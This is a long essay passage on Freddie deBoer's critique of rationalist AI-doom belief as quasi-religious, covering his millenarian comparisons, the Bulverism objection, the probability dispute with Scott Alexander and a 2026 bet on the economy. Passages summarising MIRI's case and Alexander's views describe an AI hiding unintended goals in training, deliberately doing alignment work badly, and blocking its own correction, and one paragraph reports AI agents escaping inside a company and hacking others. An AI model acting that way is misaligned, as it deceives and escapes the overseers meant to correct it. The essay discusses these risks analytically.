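# Freddie deBoer's critique of the rationalists and AI doom as quasi-religious belief

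## DeBoer, the rationalists and the predictions in dispute

Freddie deBoer is an American essayist who has argued since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 that artificial intelligence (AI) will change human life much less than either its promoters or its most frightened critics expect. His chief opponents are the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around the web forum LessWrong and the blogs of the writer Scott Alexander. Many rationalists believe that advanced AI will probably, or quite possibly, kill or permanently disempower humanity, a prediction known as AI doom. DeBoer groups this prediction with its opposite, that AI will abolish poverty, sickness and even death, and traces both to an old human habit of expecting the end of ordinary life.

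### DeBoer's work and his writing on AI

DeBoer, who comes from Connecticut, has written for newspapers, magazines and websites since 2008 and now publishes his essays on AI mainly in his Substack newsletter. He calls himself a "Marxist of an old-school variety", though he often quarrels with the American left. His first book, *The Cult of Smart* (2020), accuses school reformers of ignoring inborn differences in academic ability. His second, *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement* (2023), attacks people and institutions that he believes took advantage of Black Lives Matter. He published a novel, *The Mind Reels*, in 2025 and another nonfiction book, *All in Your Head*, in 2026.

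DeBoer's academic training is in English. He took a doctorate at Purdue University in 2015 with a dissertation on writing assessment and educational testing, centred on the CLA+, a standardized test for college students. That background prepares him to ask whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, but it does not teach him how a neural network works. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he responds to enthusiasts' claims that AI can teach by objecting that researchers have not yet even asked the question at the necessary scale. This is a reasonable objection from an education researcher. He also writes in the essay that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, cannot reason, but he has no special authority on that question.

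This matters less than it might, because his central argument is about how often people have expected a great break in history and why the expectation appeals to them. His opponents don't necessarily have stronger credentials either. Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he mostly just writes about AI and that he regretted not being a technical genius who could help solve the problem.

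DeBoer's writing on the subject runs as follows:

- **Late 2022 onward.** After ChatGPT's debut he begins to question, in his newsletter and elsewhere, whether LLMs will alter the world.
- **Summer 2023.** The *Boston Globe* publishes an overview of his doubts.
- **May 10, 2024.** DeBoer, in *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet*, predicts that the real danger is a slow surrender of everyday choices to recommendation algorithms.
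- **2024.** He argues from probability that people should distrust the feeling of living at history's turning point, an argument that goes by the name of the Temporal Copernican Principle.
- **June 25, 2025.** DeBoer, in *So is Everybody Giving Up On, Like... Doing Things?*, explains that he will not let an LLM write for him, partly because the results are poor and partly because writing is what he enjoys.
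- **Mid-2025.** In *The Rage of the AI Guy* he compares the hopes and fears around AI with end-times religion.
- **February 2026.** He offers Alexander a $5,000 bet that the economy will remain basically "normal" for three years, choosing economic measures because, in a passage that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, they are "more-or-less objective and measurable".

His politics show in these pieces too. He complains that forecasters leave out labor, regulation and monopoly, as if a technology's powers alone determined what a society did with it. This is a familiar Marxist complaint, and it is stronger against predictions about jobs and growth than against the claim the rationalists care about most, that a sufficiently capable machine could escape social control altogether.

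### LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Alexander

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and according to The Decoder, his writings did much to shape the community's discussions of rationality, decision theory and threats to human survival. A long series of his posts now fills the six volumes of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which begin with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Rationalists try to apply that rule to ordinary opinions, so they tend to attach a percentage to what they believe, including beliefs about the end of the world. The percentages are meant to make people state how sure they are and to show when they change their minds, though outsiders often find the practice strange.

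Yudkowsky was at first optimistic about superhuman AI. In a hostile profile, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) traces three stages in his thinking: a teenage delight in the idea of superhuman intelligence, then a belief that it might be malign but that people could align it with human values, and finally the conviction that it will kill everyone. Aligning an AI means getting it to have the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky's nonprofit began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to create a superhuman AI, and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building one. Watkins adds that Yudkowsky now denies that anyone could ever align an AI, but this overstates the position he and his colleagues defend, which concerns AI built with anything like present methods and understanding.

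Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was plainly not going to solve alignment. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, so the publicity around chatbots does not explain his despair, and deBoer's account of AI hype as a product of the past few years fits Yudkowsky poorly. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, put their case to a general audience in the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

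Alexander is the community's most widely read essayist, first on the blog *Slate Star Codex* and now on *Astral Codex Ten*. He writes about medicine, psychiatry, politics and many other subjects, and deBoer openly admires much of his work. In 2025 Alexander helped the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and risked losing a fortune in stock options by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander told Patel that forecasts this detailed usually end in total humiliation, and that readers would not expect this one to be an exception.

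The rationalists share many members, a taste for calculation and part of their moral outlook with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority because far more people may live then than now. Anyone who accepts that premise will take even a modest chance of extinction very seriously. But many effective altruists give their money to fight malaria, and people can fear that AI will kill them without holding any theory about future generations.

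### The argument for doom, and how sure its supporters are

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI need not stop improving at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. An AI that could improve its own design might advance even faster. To do long and difficult work, such a system would have to pursue goals and find ways around obstacles. Developers don't write goals into a modern AI but train it until its behaviour looks right, and an AI can behave well in training while having goals they didn't intend. If a system far more capable than people pursued them, many such goals would leave no place for humans,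 who use up resources and might try to switch it off. Engineers normally learn by watching things fail and repairing them, but by the time of its first serious failure, this system could prevent anyone from correcting it.

Alexander accepts much of this but gives a far lower probability. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) puts the chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity at 50 percent if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage, and at 20 percent given the work they actually do. He mainly doubts the step about goals. Current LLMs seem surprisingly friendly to him, and experiments suggest that training a model to be good in some respects can improve the rest of its behaviour. He also thinks that millions of copies of AIs doing research, even if no cleverer than the best humans, might solve alignment before any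 AI becomes unstoppable. But he acknowledges that a badly aligned AI might pretend to help while deliberately doing the work badly. He and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether AI help with alignment will arrive in time and whether people can trust it.

The 20 percent is Alexander's "p(doom)", the community's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it covers only AIs that want humanity gone. If that does not happen, he sees a 30 percent chance that human potential suffers some other permanent loss, through a partly misaligned AI, a tyranny that controls an obedient one, or a war or engineered plague along the way. This moderate's estimates therefore imply a 44 percent chance of doom in the broad sense (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30). He declines to lower the 20 percent to about 12 percent to account for a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree to pause AI development,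 partly because a pause may only postpone the danger. He concedes that he may have grown attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low.

Other estimates vary widely. Yudkowsky once told a reporter 99.5 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. At a summit on existential risk in early 2026, 59 attendees estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 percent and their mean 34 percent, though people who attend such a summit are not a neutral sample. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has at different times said 10 percent within twenty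 years, more than 50 percent, and 10 to 20 percent. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

He is right about that, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and the people quoted do not all mean the same thing by doom. The percentages are useful for showing who disagrees with whom and by how much, but they are not evidence against deBoer, since a person who sincerely says 20 percent may be relying on a good argument or on a mood.

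*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents bear on whether AI systems will do things their makers never wanted. They fall well short of a takeover, and Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

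### Who counts as an "AI maximalist"

DeBoer calls his opponents "AI maximalists", a term he uses for anyone who expects AI to overturn human life soon, for good or ill. He deliberately groups doomers with utopians. They predict opposite outcomes, he wrote in 2024, but both expect AI to end the status quo, and he thinks many people find that attractive even in its terrible version. By the time of *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the group had grown to include people with quite different beliefs, among them Alexander, the posters on LessWrong and Reddit, the political writer Yascha Mounk and half a dozen well-known journalists.

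Those who expect catastrophe, led by Yudkowsky and Soares, claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence by current methods, everyone will die. They want governments to prevent this. The claim does not require AI to arrive by a certain date, and they would be relieved if the AI industry went bankrupt tomorrow.

Optimists expect the same technology to save humanity. DeBoer lists their hopes, including the end of need, travel to the stars and the end of death, and in the 2025 essay he describes Reddit users who count on AI to make them rich and ruin the people they dislike. Both optimists and catastrophists believe that superintelligence is possible and would decide humanity's fate, so the young Yudkowsky could move from one camp to the other without changing his mind about the power of AI.

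Besides his figures for disaster, Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20 percent chance that it would also look like one to people today. So deBoer has some reason to see him as someone who expects the ordinary world to end one way or another. It is harder to defend deBoer's calling him "an AI enthusiast" in the wager, in a passage that *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reproduces. Four months later Alexander wrote that he was "nervously but committedly supporting" activism for a pause in AI development.

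Among journalists, DeBoer names Ezra Klein, Derek Thompson, Ross Douthat, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and he discusses Mounk at greatest length, for writing that history will divide into the time before AI and the time after. But a person can expect large changes in work, schooling and politics without believing that superintelligence is near, or even possible. DeBoer complained that Klein and Thompson had invited only maximalists onto their podcasts and no sceptics. Klein's later interview with Yudkowsky does not answer that complaint, because Yudkowsky doubts the safety of AI, not its power. Still, the questions in the notes for that episode of The Ezra Klein Show, which include what makes Yudkowsky so certain and why he has failed to persuade more people, suggest that Klein was not yet convinced.

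Several years of flat productivity and steady employment would be strong evidence against Mounk's picture but would barely affect MIRI's, which concerns a machine that nobody has yet built. A run of well-behaved and increasingly capable AI systems would weaken the case for catastrophe and strengthen the hope of deliverance. DeBoer's account of motive is also more plausible for some of these people than for others. A wish to escape commuting, student debt and old age could well lead someone to expect an AI that abolishes them, but DeBoer needs a further argument to show that the same wish leads people to expect an AI that kills their children.

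## Belief in AI as a longing for deliverance: the 2025 essay and its critics

DeBoer gave his fullest account of why people believe in an AI transformation in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. He had published it by early August 2025, since The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025), a discussion thread on a forum with many rationalist readers, contains a long reply to it. In the essay he complains about the evidence for such a transformation and offers a theory of why people believe in it anyway, and the theory drew the sharper replies.

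### From diabetes to the end times

The essay starts from a passing remark in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which describes companies that read the genomes of IVF embryos so that parents can implant the one with the best health prospects. DeBoer admired the post as patient and well informed until he reached a passage near the end. Doctors diagnose type II diabetes at an average age of 45, so a child conceived now would mostly benefit from a lower risk around 2070. Alexander wondered whether people would still be growing old and injecting insulin by then, and added, "If not, what are we even doing here?" DeBoer took him to mean that AI will soon make medical research pointless. The prediction bothered him less than the sudden drop in standards, from careful evidence about embryos to a casual suggestion that ageing might end.

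A commenter on The Motte objected that a cure for ageing or diabetes would itself be new medical technology, so Alexander can hardly have meant that nobody should develop any. Alexander was asking how much to value a benefit 45 years away when so much may change first, which is a real problem with long commitments. DeBoer did turn that question into a promise. Still, Alexander's remark depends on arguments he makes elsewhere, and a reader who doesn't know them has to take his word for it.

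DeBoer then says that the maximalists dominate the news yet seem furious with the few people who disagree. He cites Alexander's swipes at him, the mood on Reddit, and an essay in which Mounk attacked the writer Jia Tolentino, who had said that she doesn't like, trust, or use LLMs. DeBoer reasons that they would not be so defensive if they were as confident as they claim, and concludes that the belief must meet an emotional need.

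This is weak evidence, because people who think others are ignoring a lethal danger will get angry whether or not the danger is real. DeBoer's own prose isn't calm either. The same commenter on The Motte also pointed out that deBoer had changed the meaning of a quotation from Mounk by adding a gloss. Mounk had written that he found it hard to act on "that knowledge", which in context meant his claim that AI gets too little hype, but deBoer's gloss was about AI reorganising the species.

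DeBoer argues more broadly that millenarianism, the belief that the present order is about to end in a sudden and total transformation, is a constant of human life, and that people often practise it without knowing. His examples are Christians who divide time at the sacrifice of Jesus, Muslims who await the Mahdi, the Māori movement Pai Mārire, the Xhosa who slaughtered their cattle, and the Jacobins of the French Revolution. Believers in AI reply that they are right where the others were wrong because they are smarter, but deBoer points out that earlier believers thought so too.

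DeBoer says the present enthusiasm for AI rests on "twin pillars". The first is discontent with modern life. He argues that people no longer share a picture of lives that are "ordinary but noble and valuable", and that stagnant institutions have led them to believe gradual improvement is impossible. The second is the tendency of any conscious being to assume that its own time must be the most important, an idea he had already developed into an argument from probability. He does not consider this tendency a character flaw, and he admits that he has to resist it too.

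DeBoer ends the essay by declaring that Alexander, Mounk and the rest are not really talking about AI. In his paraphrase, they are saying "take this weight from off of me". He thinks they want to be free of pointless meetings, student loans and traffic, as well as disease, ageing and death. He answers that this is the only life anyone gets, and that people have to find the courage to live it.

### How well the historical examples fit

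DeBoer's list is roughly accurate. His one clear mistake is to describe Pai Mārire as a belief in "the coming of the archangel Gabriel". It was a religious movement that the Māori prophet Te Ua Haumēne founded in 1862 after a vision in which, by his account, Gabriel appeared to him. Its followers hoped for deliverance from European domination. DeBoer's description of the Mahdi is merely too sweeping, since Muslims differ about who the Mahdi will be and how much the doctrine matters.

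The Xhosa case is the most terrible and best supports deBoer's argument. The Xhosa had lost land to the British in repeated wars, and a lung disease was destroying their herds. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about fifteen, reported that spirits had told the people to kill their cattle and destroy their grain. She said the dead would then rise, new herds would appear and the white settlers would be gone. The Xhosa killed several hundred thousand animals, and tens of thousands of people starved.

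That background is a problem for the comparison. The Māori and the Xhosa turned to prophecy during conquest and dispossession, while the AI believers deBoer describes are troubled by commuting and forgotten streaming subscriptions. Almost everyone in a rich country has troubles of that size, including people who never think about AI.

The Jacobins fit less well because, although they never got their republic of virtue, the old regime they attacked did fall, and much of it never came back. Their example shows that people can correctly see that an order is ending even if they misjudge what will follow.

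All these examples also come from Christianity or Islam, or from societies that had met Christian missionaries or grown out of a Christian past, so they cannot by themselves show that the habit is universal. DeBoer could have strengthened his case with an example from outside these traditions, such as the Chinese rebels who rallied more than once around the expected arrival of Maitreya, the future Buddha.

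The Human Genome Project, which deBoer also uses, is a better comparison for a technical forecast. Very clever people expected it to transform medicine, and some futurists hoped it would help to end death. He calls the results notoriously underwhelming, which is fair given those promises. But the embryo screening he praises at the start of the same essay, and says might prove to be a big deal, depends on decades of genome research. The revolution did come, though it was later and smaller than promised.

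### Klein's refusal and Douthat's longing

DeBoer later applied the diagnosis to two *New York Times* columnists whom he likes. In *What Do Ezra Klein and Miranda July Have in Common?*, deBoer (2025) pairs one of them, Klein, with July, a novelist and filmmaker who writes about sexual reinvention in middle age. He thinks both refuse to accept the mundane, with July looking for deliverance in desire and Klein in technology. He writes that Klein "wants to believe" that something will lift the weight of ordinary existence. DeBoer finds Klein entirely sincere and says his sincerity is the problem.

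Klein supposedly can't let go of the futures of *Star Trek*, *Blade Runner* and *Terminator*, and only the first is a place where most people would choose to live. DeBoer evidently thinks that people who wish to escape the ordinary can be drawn to a frightening future as easily as to a pleasant one.

DeBoer is less careful about where Klein got the idea. He quotes Klein as writing that "person after person" had told him artificial general intelligence was close, and objects that they all had a financial stake in that impression. Klein's original sentence mentioned people from government as well as from AI labs, but deBoer replaced that part with an ellipsis.

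DeBoer turned his criticism to Douthat early in 2026, after Douthat had urged readers to pay more attention to AI and pointed them to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post messages to one another. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer presents AI as one more thing for Douthat to long for. He finds "longing" in everything Douthat has written: the memoir of a student who wanted Harvard to be a nobler place, the book about wanting to recover from a chronic illness, the defence of religious belief, and even the fantasy novel.

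This reading is perceptive as literary criticism, and deBoer plainly means it kindly. It is much weaker as an explanation of Douthat's opinion about AI, because a critic who already knows the conclusion can find longing in almost any body of work. DeBoer has less evidence about Klein, and substitutes a joke for it when he "guarantees" that Klein spent much of his childhood convincing himself that the hoverboards in *Back to the Future Part II* were real.

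### The charge of Bulverism

The long reply on The Motte accuses deBoer of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that the belief is false. Lewis wrote that you must show a man is wrong "before you start explaining why he is wrong". The reply borrows an example from him. If you say you have €2,000 in the bank, I might answer that you only say so because your spending embarrasses you. I may be right about your embarrassment, but I can only learn the balance by checking the account.

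The reply is forceful because its writer concedes so much. The writer expects general AI later than the doomers and utopians do, thinks much of the talk about LLMs is hype, and even agrees that wishful thinking probably plays some part. But the writer argues that even if every maximalist were afraid of boredom and death, that would not be evidence for or against their predictions.

DeBoer is only partly guilty, because he does argue about the facts, as the reply acknowledges. He describes errors that LLMs make, recalls forecasts that failed, and compares AI's effects so far with those of electricity and the car. If these arguments succeed, Lewis's rule allows him to ask how so many intelligent people went wrong. But in 2025 they could show at most that AI had not yet had much effect. The predictions in dispute concerned later years, so he was explaining an error he had not yet established.

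Motive can also matter, however, because most people cannot judge the technical case themselves. If they worry about AI, it is because people they respect are worried. They treat those people's belief as evidence, and any reason to think the belief comes from longing weakens that evidence. DeBoer's diagnosis is therefore relevant to a reader who trusts Alexander's remark about 2070 because Alexander is usually careful. It has no bearing on the steps of MIRI's argument, which anyone can examine without knowing who wrote them.

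### What failed prophecies can show

Before deBoer's essay, rationalists and effective altruists had already argued about a more careful version of the comparison with religion. In *The AI messiah*, Ryan Briggs (2022) imagines a man who tells you that God is coming to earth, perhaps in twenty years, perhaps in two hundred. The man says that our descendants may fill the galaxy if we prepare, and that we will all die, or worse, if we don't. Briggs thought that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment had the same form. He gave such arguments almost no weight, because humanity has heard many of them and every one so far has been wrong. His argument rests on this track record rather than on a theory of anyone's feelings, so the charge of Bulverism does not apply to it.

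His readers replied that the result depends on which past claims one counts. One offered three warnings that would have sounded just as wild: a physicist in 1942 describing atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 calling for a lockdown, and an Aztec scout in 1519 reporting strangers in giant boats. The Aztec ruler ignores the scout because his priests have so often been wrong about the end of the world, and he loses his empire. Briggs answered that he meant only claims that a godlike being is coming and will bring either heaven or ruin.

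Neither side can settle the dispute with historical comparisons. The physicist was right that the bomb was coming, but the bomb has not ended humanity, so the case is evidence that sudden change is possible, not that extinction is. And any list of past predictions of human extinction could contain only failed ones, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Another respondent got closer to the real difference by asking what we should think if the man could show that prayers to the approaching god already worked, that companies had made billions from them, and that they were growing more effective every year. Nongqawuse's followers could not check any part of the prophecy except by killing the cattle and waiting. Research, by contrast, can strengthen or weaken each step of MIRI's argument separately, and a person can accept one step while doubting the next.

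So the track record is a reason to start with a low probability and demand good evidence, but it doesn't show what the evidence is. Briggs later came to much the same view. He remained sceptical of messianic claims about AI, but suspected that people from cultures shaped by Christianity and related religions use messianic language to express their hopes and fears, and he warned against treating this as a reason for complacency. On his account, the religious form may come from how people describe the danger rather than from the danger itself.

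MIRI's prediction of AI catastrophe has no date, so no number of uneventful years can disprove it. Prophets have often relied on the same protection, and the resemblance should still worry the rationalists.

### Meaning without God

Other critics use the religious comparison as an accusation. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres describes these beliefs together as a new secular religion, invented by atheists whose lives lacked meaning. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan answers that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so. Brennan adds that if working together for a better world makes a community a religion, that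 reflects well on religion.

This reply answers Torres well but deBoer only in part, because even an entirely innocent wish can distort a person's judgment. DeBoer finds the longing endearing in Klein and touching in Douthat, not sinister, but he complains that it makes them credulous.

Brennan also describes how these people live, which is more damaging to deBoer's case. Many of them don't go nearly as far as their arguments might lead them. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets, and others develop vaccines while worrying that the end of the world will make their work pointless. The Xhosa believers destroyed their own food, but people who keep funding malaria nets are not behaving as if ordinary life were about to stop, though Alexander's "what are we even doing here?" shows the temptation to do so.

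The rationalists knew early on that they might fool themselves. LessWrong grew out of a blog about the ways people lie to themselves, including through fear and self-aggrandizement, and The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes how the promise of self-improvement and philosophical talk drew readers in. In a 2007 post, *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift toward cultishness unless its members keep working against it, and that having a good cause does not protect them. Knowing about the risk does not make the community immune to it, but deBoer writes as though nobody there had ever considered it.

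### What the longing explains

DeBoer's theory best fits people who place their hopes in AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) similarly reads the promises of futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil as a dream that technology will free the mind from a mortal body. People who expect AI to abolish ageing within their lifetimes have an obvious motive for believing it and should check the reasoning with extra care.

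Belief in AI doom is harder to explain as a wish. End-times movements usually promise the faithful a good outcome, such as going to heaven or, for the Xhosa, getting back their dead and their cattle. In Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, everyone dies, including the people who gave the warning.

DeBoer's best answer is to drop the claim that believers long for deliverance and keep the claim that their belief gives them a sense of importance. If AI may kill everyone, then the present is the most important time in history, the fate of all future generations depends on a few years, and a small group of people noticed first. A frightened person can find that gratifying without wanting to die. Yudkowsky's turn from hope to despair fits this account rather well, since he continued to believe in the power of AI.

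This answer, however, explains much less. DeBoer holds that everyone, himself included, tends to think their own time is special, but a tendency everyone shares can't explain why Yudkowsky expects doom and deBoer does not. To show that longing makes the difference, one would need to know whether people who are unhappier with their lives, or more afraid of death, give higher probabilities of an AI transformation than others with the same information. DeBoer offers no evidence of that kind. The same kind of argument can also be used against sceptics. A doomer could say that sceptics insist tomorrow will be like today because they cannot bear to think that their children may be in danger, and this would prove equally little.

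Concern about AI has also spread well beyond LessWrong. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. So many signatures from inside the industry would be surprising if the fear came only from the peculiar culture of one internet community.

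The signatures are less surprising given how long the rationalists and the AI industry have overlapped. Alexander's co-author Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in general AI. Some signatories may have picked up both the ambition to build it and the fear of it from the same blogs, so the 1,100 signatures are not all independent judgments. They are not all predictions of doom either, because a person can want a slower pace without thinking extinction likely.

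DeBoer could fairly add that people who build AI for a living have more reason than most to feel that history depends on their work. But they also work with these systems every day, and neither hype nor impatience to escape ordinary life easily explains why they would ask governments to help slow the work their employers are racing to finish.

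## Whether we live in a special time: the 2024 probability argument and the 2026 wager

DeBoer also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone longing for deliverance. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), he asks how likely it is that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform humanity soon, happens to be alive for the most important period in human history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. DeBoer supposes that they will last at least another 50,000 and that Harari will live to 100. Harari would then be alive for only a tiny fraction of human history, and deBoer thinks it a very bad bet that the most important period falls within it.

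DeBoer puts 100 years out of 300,000 at 0.33 percent, but the correct figure is 0.033 percent. The error makes his argument look ten times weaker than it is on his own assumptions.

The name comes from cosmology, where the Copernican principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer wants commentators to be equally modest about time. He allows that people could be living in a special period, but says anyone who believes this needs "extraordinary evidence", especially since people are so inclined to overrate their own era.

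DeBoer answers two obvious objections. More people are alive now than ever before, but they are only about 7 percent of all the humans who have existed. And although economic growth took off after 1800, he says that it has slowed sharply since about 1970 and that the iPhone matters far less than electricity, plumbing or the germ theory of disease.

The second answer damages deBoer's case. If the years from about 1830 to 1970 were as consequential as he says, then an extraordinary period of 140 years, or about 0.05 percent of his 300,000, ended only about fifty years ago. Someone born in 1880 who followed the Temporal Copernican Principle would have expected an ordinary life and been badly wrong.

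### Years, people or progress

Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, first tested the principle on the past. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Alexander thinks the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime, although by deBoer's reckoning each had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Alexander calls them "three-in-a-thousand coincidences", repeating the decimal-point error he had just corrected in deBoer. The climate example is shaky, since he admits in a footnote that a larger change took place 130,000 years ago, though over several thousand years. The nuclear example is solid, because for nearly all of human history nobody had the means to destroy civilisation.

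Alexander's explanation, loosely based on an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that different kinds of events are spread differently over history. Asteroids strike at random over time, so deBoer's calculation is right for them. Great playwrights appear in proportion to the number of people, so the chance that the greatest of all is alive today is about 7 percent. But nuclear weapons, global warming and superintelligent machines depend on technology, and Alexander argues that we should expect them in proportion to technical progress.

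Progress is hard to measure. World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two thirds of all the growth in history has happened in his lifetime. Alexander thinks this measure overstates the importance of recent inventions. A new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more corn than an agricultural revolution that raises it from 10 to 100, but the revolution matters far more. He therefore prefers a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling equally. He also tries total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, because people who believe in a slowdown usually cite it.

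| What the events keep pace with | Share falling in deBoer's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.033% |
| People born | 7% |
| World output | 66% |
| World output, logarithmic | 20% |
| Total factor productivity | 35% |
| Total factor productivity, logarithmic | 15% |

The largest share is 2,000 times the smallest. Allowing for the slowdown since 1970 makes little difference by comparison, lowering Alexander's preferred figure only from 20 percent to 15 percent.

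He settles on a 15 percent chance that the greatest advance in history so far happens during deBoer's life. He then uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the singularity, an economic change as large as the coming of agriculture or industry. Two such changes have happened, so he doubles the 15 percent to get about a 30 percent chance of another in a lifetime.

These figures are rough. Alexander read the productivity shares off a chart by eye. The 20 percent holds only if the count starts when world output was about half a trillion dollars. If it starts with five million hunter-gatherers each producing the equivalent of $1,000 a year, the share falls to about 11 percent. Two past events are also very little evidence for a rate. The 15 percent describes progress deBoer has already lived through without a singularity, so the forecast requires roughly as much progress again in the rest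 of his life. Alexander dismisses most of these problems as a matter of a factor of two or three, and even a third of 30 percent is still 300 times deBoer's figure.

Alexander is less sure about the probability of an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all humans would have been alive to see it, so a person who had predicted it would not have been absurdly lucky. But he recognizes that this is not the probability that the world will end in our lifetime, because it might last millions of years more, and the people alive today would then be a tiny share of all humans. He suspects that the Carter Doomsday Argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence of how many births there will ever be, could provide that probability. He doesn't trust himself to do the calculation, so his "maybe 7%" for an apocalypse is a guess.

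### How much evidence would be enough

DeBoer and Alexander agree that evidence can overturn a prior probability, the probability a claim has before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Alexander's example is a baby with a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles who looks out of the maternity ward and sees the Hollywood sign. But the lower the prior, the stronger the evidence has to be. By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts at 0.033 percent needs evidence 3,000 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 30 percent needs evidence only 2.3 times likelier. DeBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence is correct if great changes occur at a steady rate over time, but much too strict if their rate rises with technological progress.

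A commenter on deBoer's essay compared him to an airline passenger who calculates the tiny odds of a crash after a wing has come off. The commenter was thinking of nuclear weapons, and the comparison works for them because everyone can see them. People disagree about whether the wing has come off with AI, and counting years or people can't settle that.

Philosophers had already debated a more careful version of the question. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", and William MacAskill doubted it in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). MacAskill asked whether people today have more influence over the long-run future than anyone else ever will. If humanity survives, future people will vastly outnumber us, so the chance that we are the most influential of all is tiny before we look at the evidence. But he found it plausible that our time is unusually influential,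 which is a much weaker claim. DeBoer asks about the "most important period" and, in the next sentence, about "a particularly important period", as though the same calculation answered both, even though only one period can be the most important. Another of his commenters could not name an uneventful century in recorded history.

Ord answered MacAskill that influence should fall disproportionately on early generations, because once a catastrophe ends humanity or a decision fixes its future permanently, nobody later can prevent it. One simple way to account for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a chance of 1 in *n* + 2 at the next. After 2,500 centuries without such an event, the chance is about 0.04 percent for the next century. Unlike MacAskill's starting figure, this one does not shrink as the imagined future grows longer. It is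 close to deBoer's 0.033 percent because the calculation still counts in centuries. Reaching Alexander's 30 percent requires counting technical progress instead, and that choice has to be justified by what we know about technology, not by the rules of probability.

Alexander himself finds his position in history suspicious. In *My AI Opinions* he gives a 66 percent chance that the singularity is closely connected with our living in a simulation. He reasons that future civilisations would especially want to simulate the period around the singularity, so a person who seems to live just before it is likelier to be simulated. DeBoer could reasonably reply that anyone who finds the coincidence this surprising should consider the more mundane explanation that no singularity is coming.

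### Seventeen ways to lose

In February 2026 deBoer turned from priors to a prediction people could check. He offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that 17 statements about the American economy would all be true on February 14, 2029.

Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, soon opened markets on the offer. The third column below gives the separate odds for each condition in mid-April 2026, from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

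| Condition | What would break it | Odds that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | A rate above the pandemic peak of almost 15% | 89% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | Growth above 10.5% a year, or a fall of more than 11% a year | 86% |
| Labor productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three | One very strong year, or an average above 6.3% | 78% |
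| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | A fall of about 21% a year in one category | 71% |
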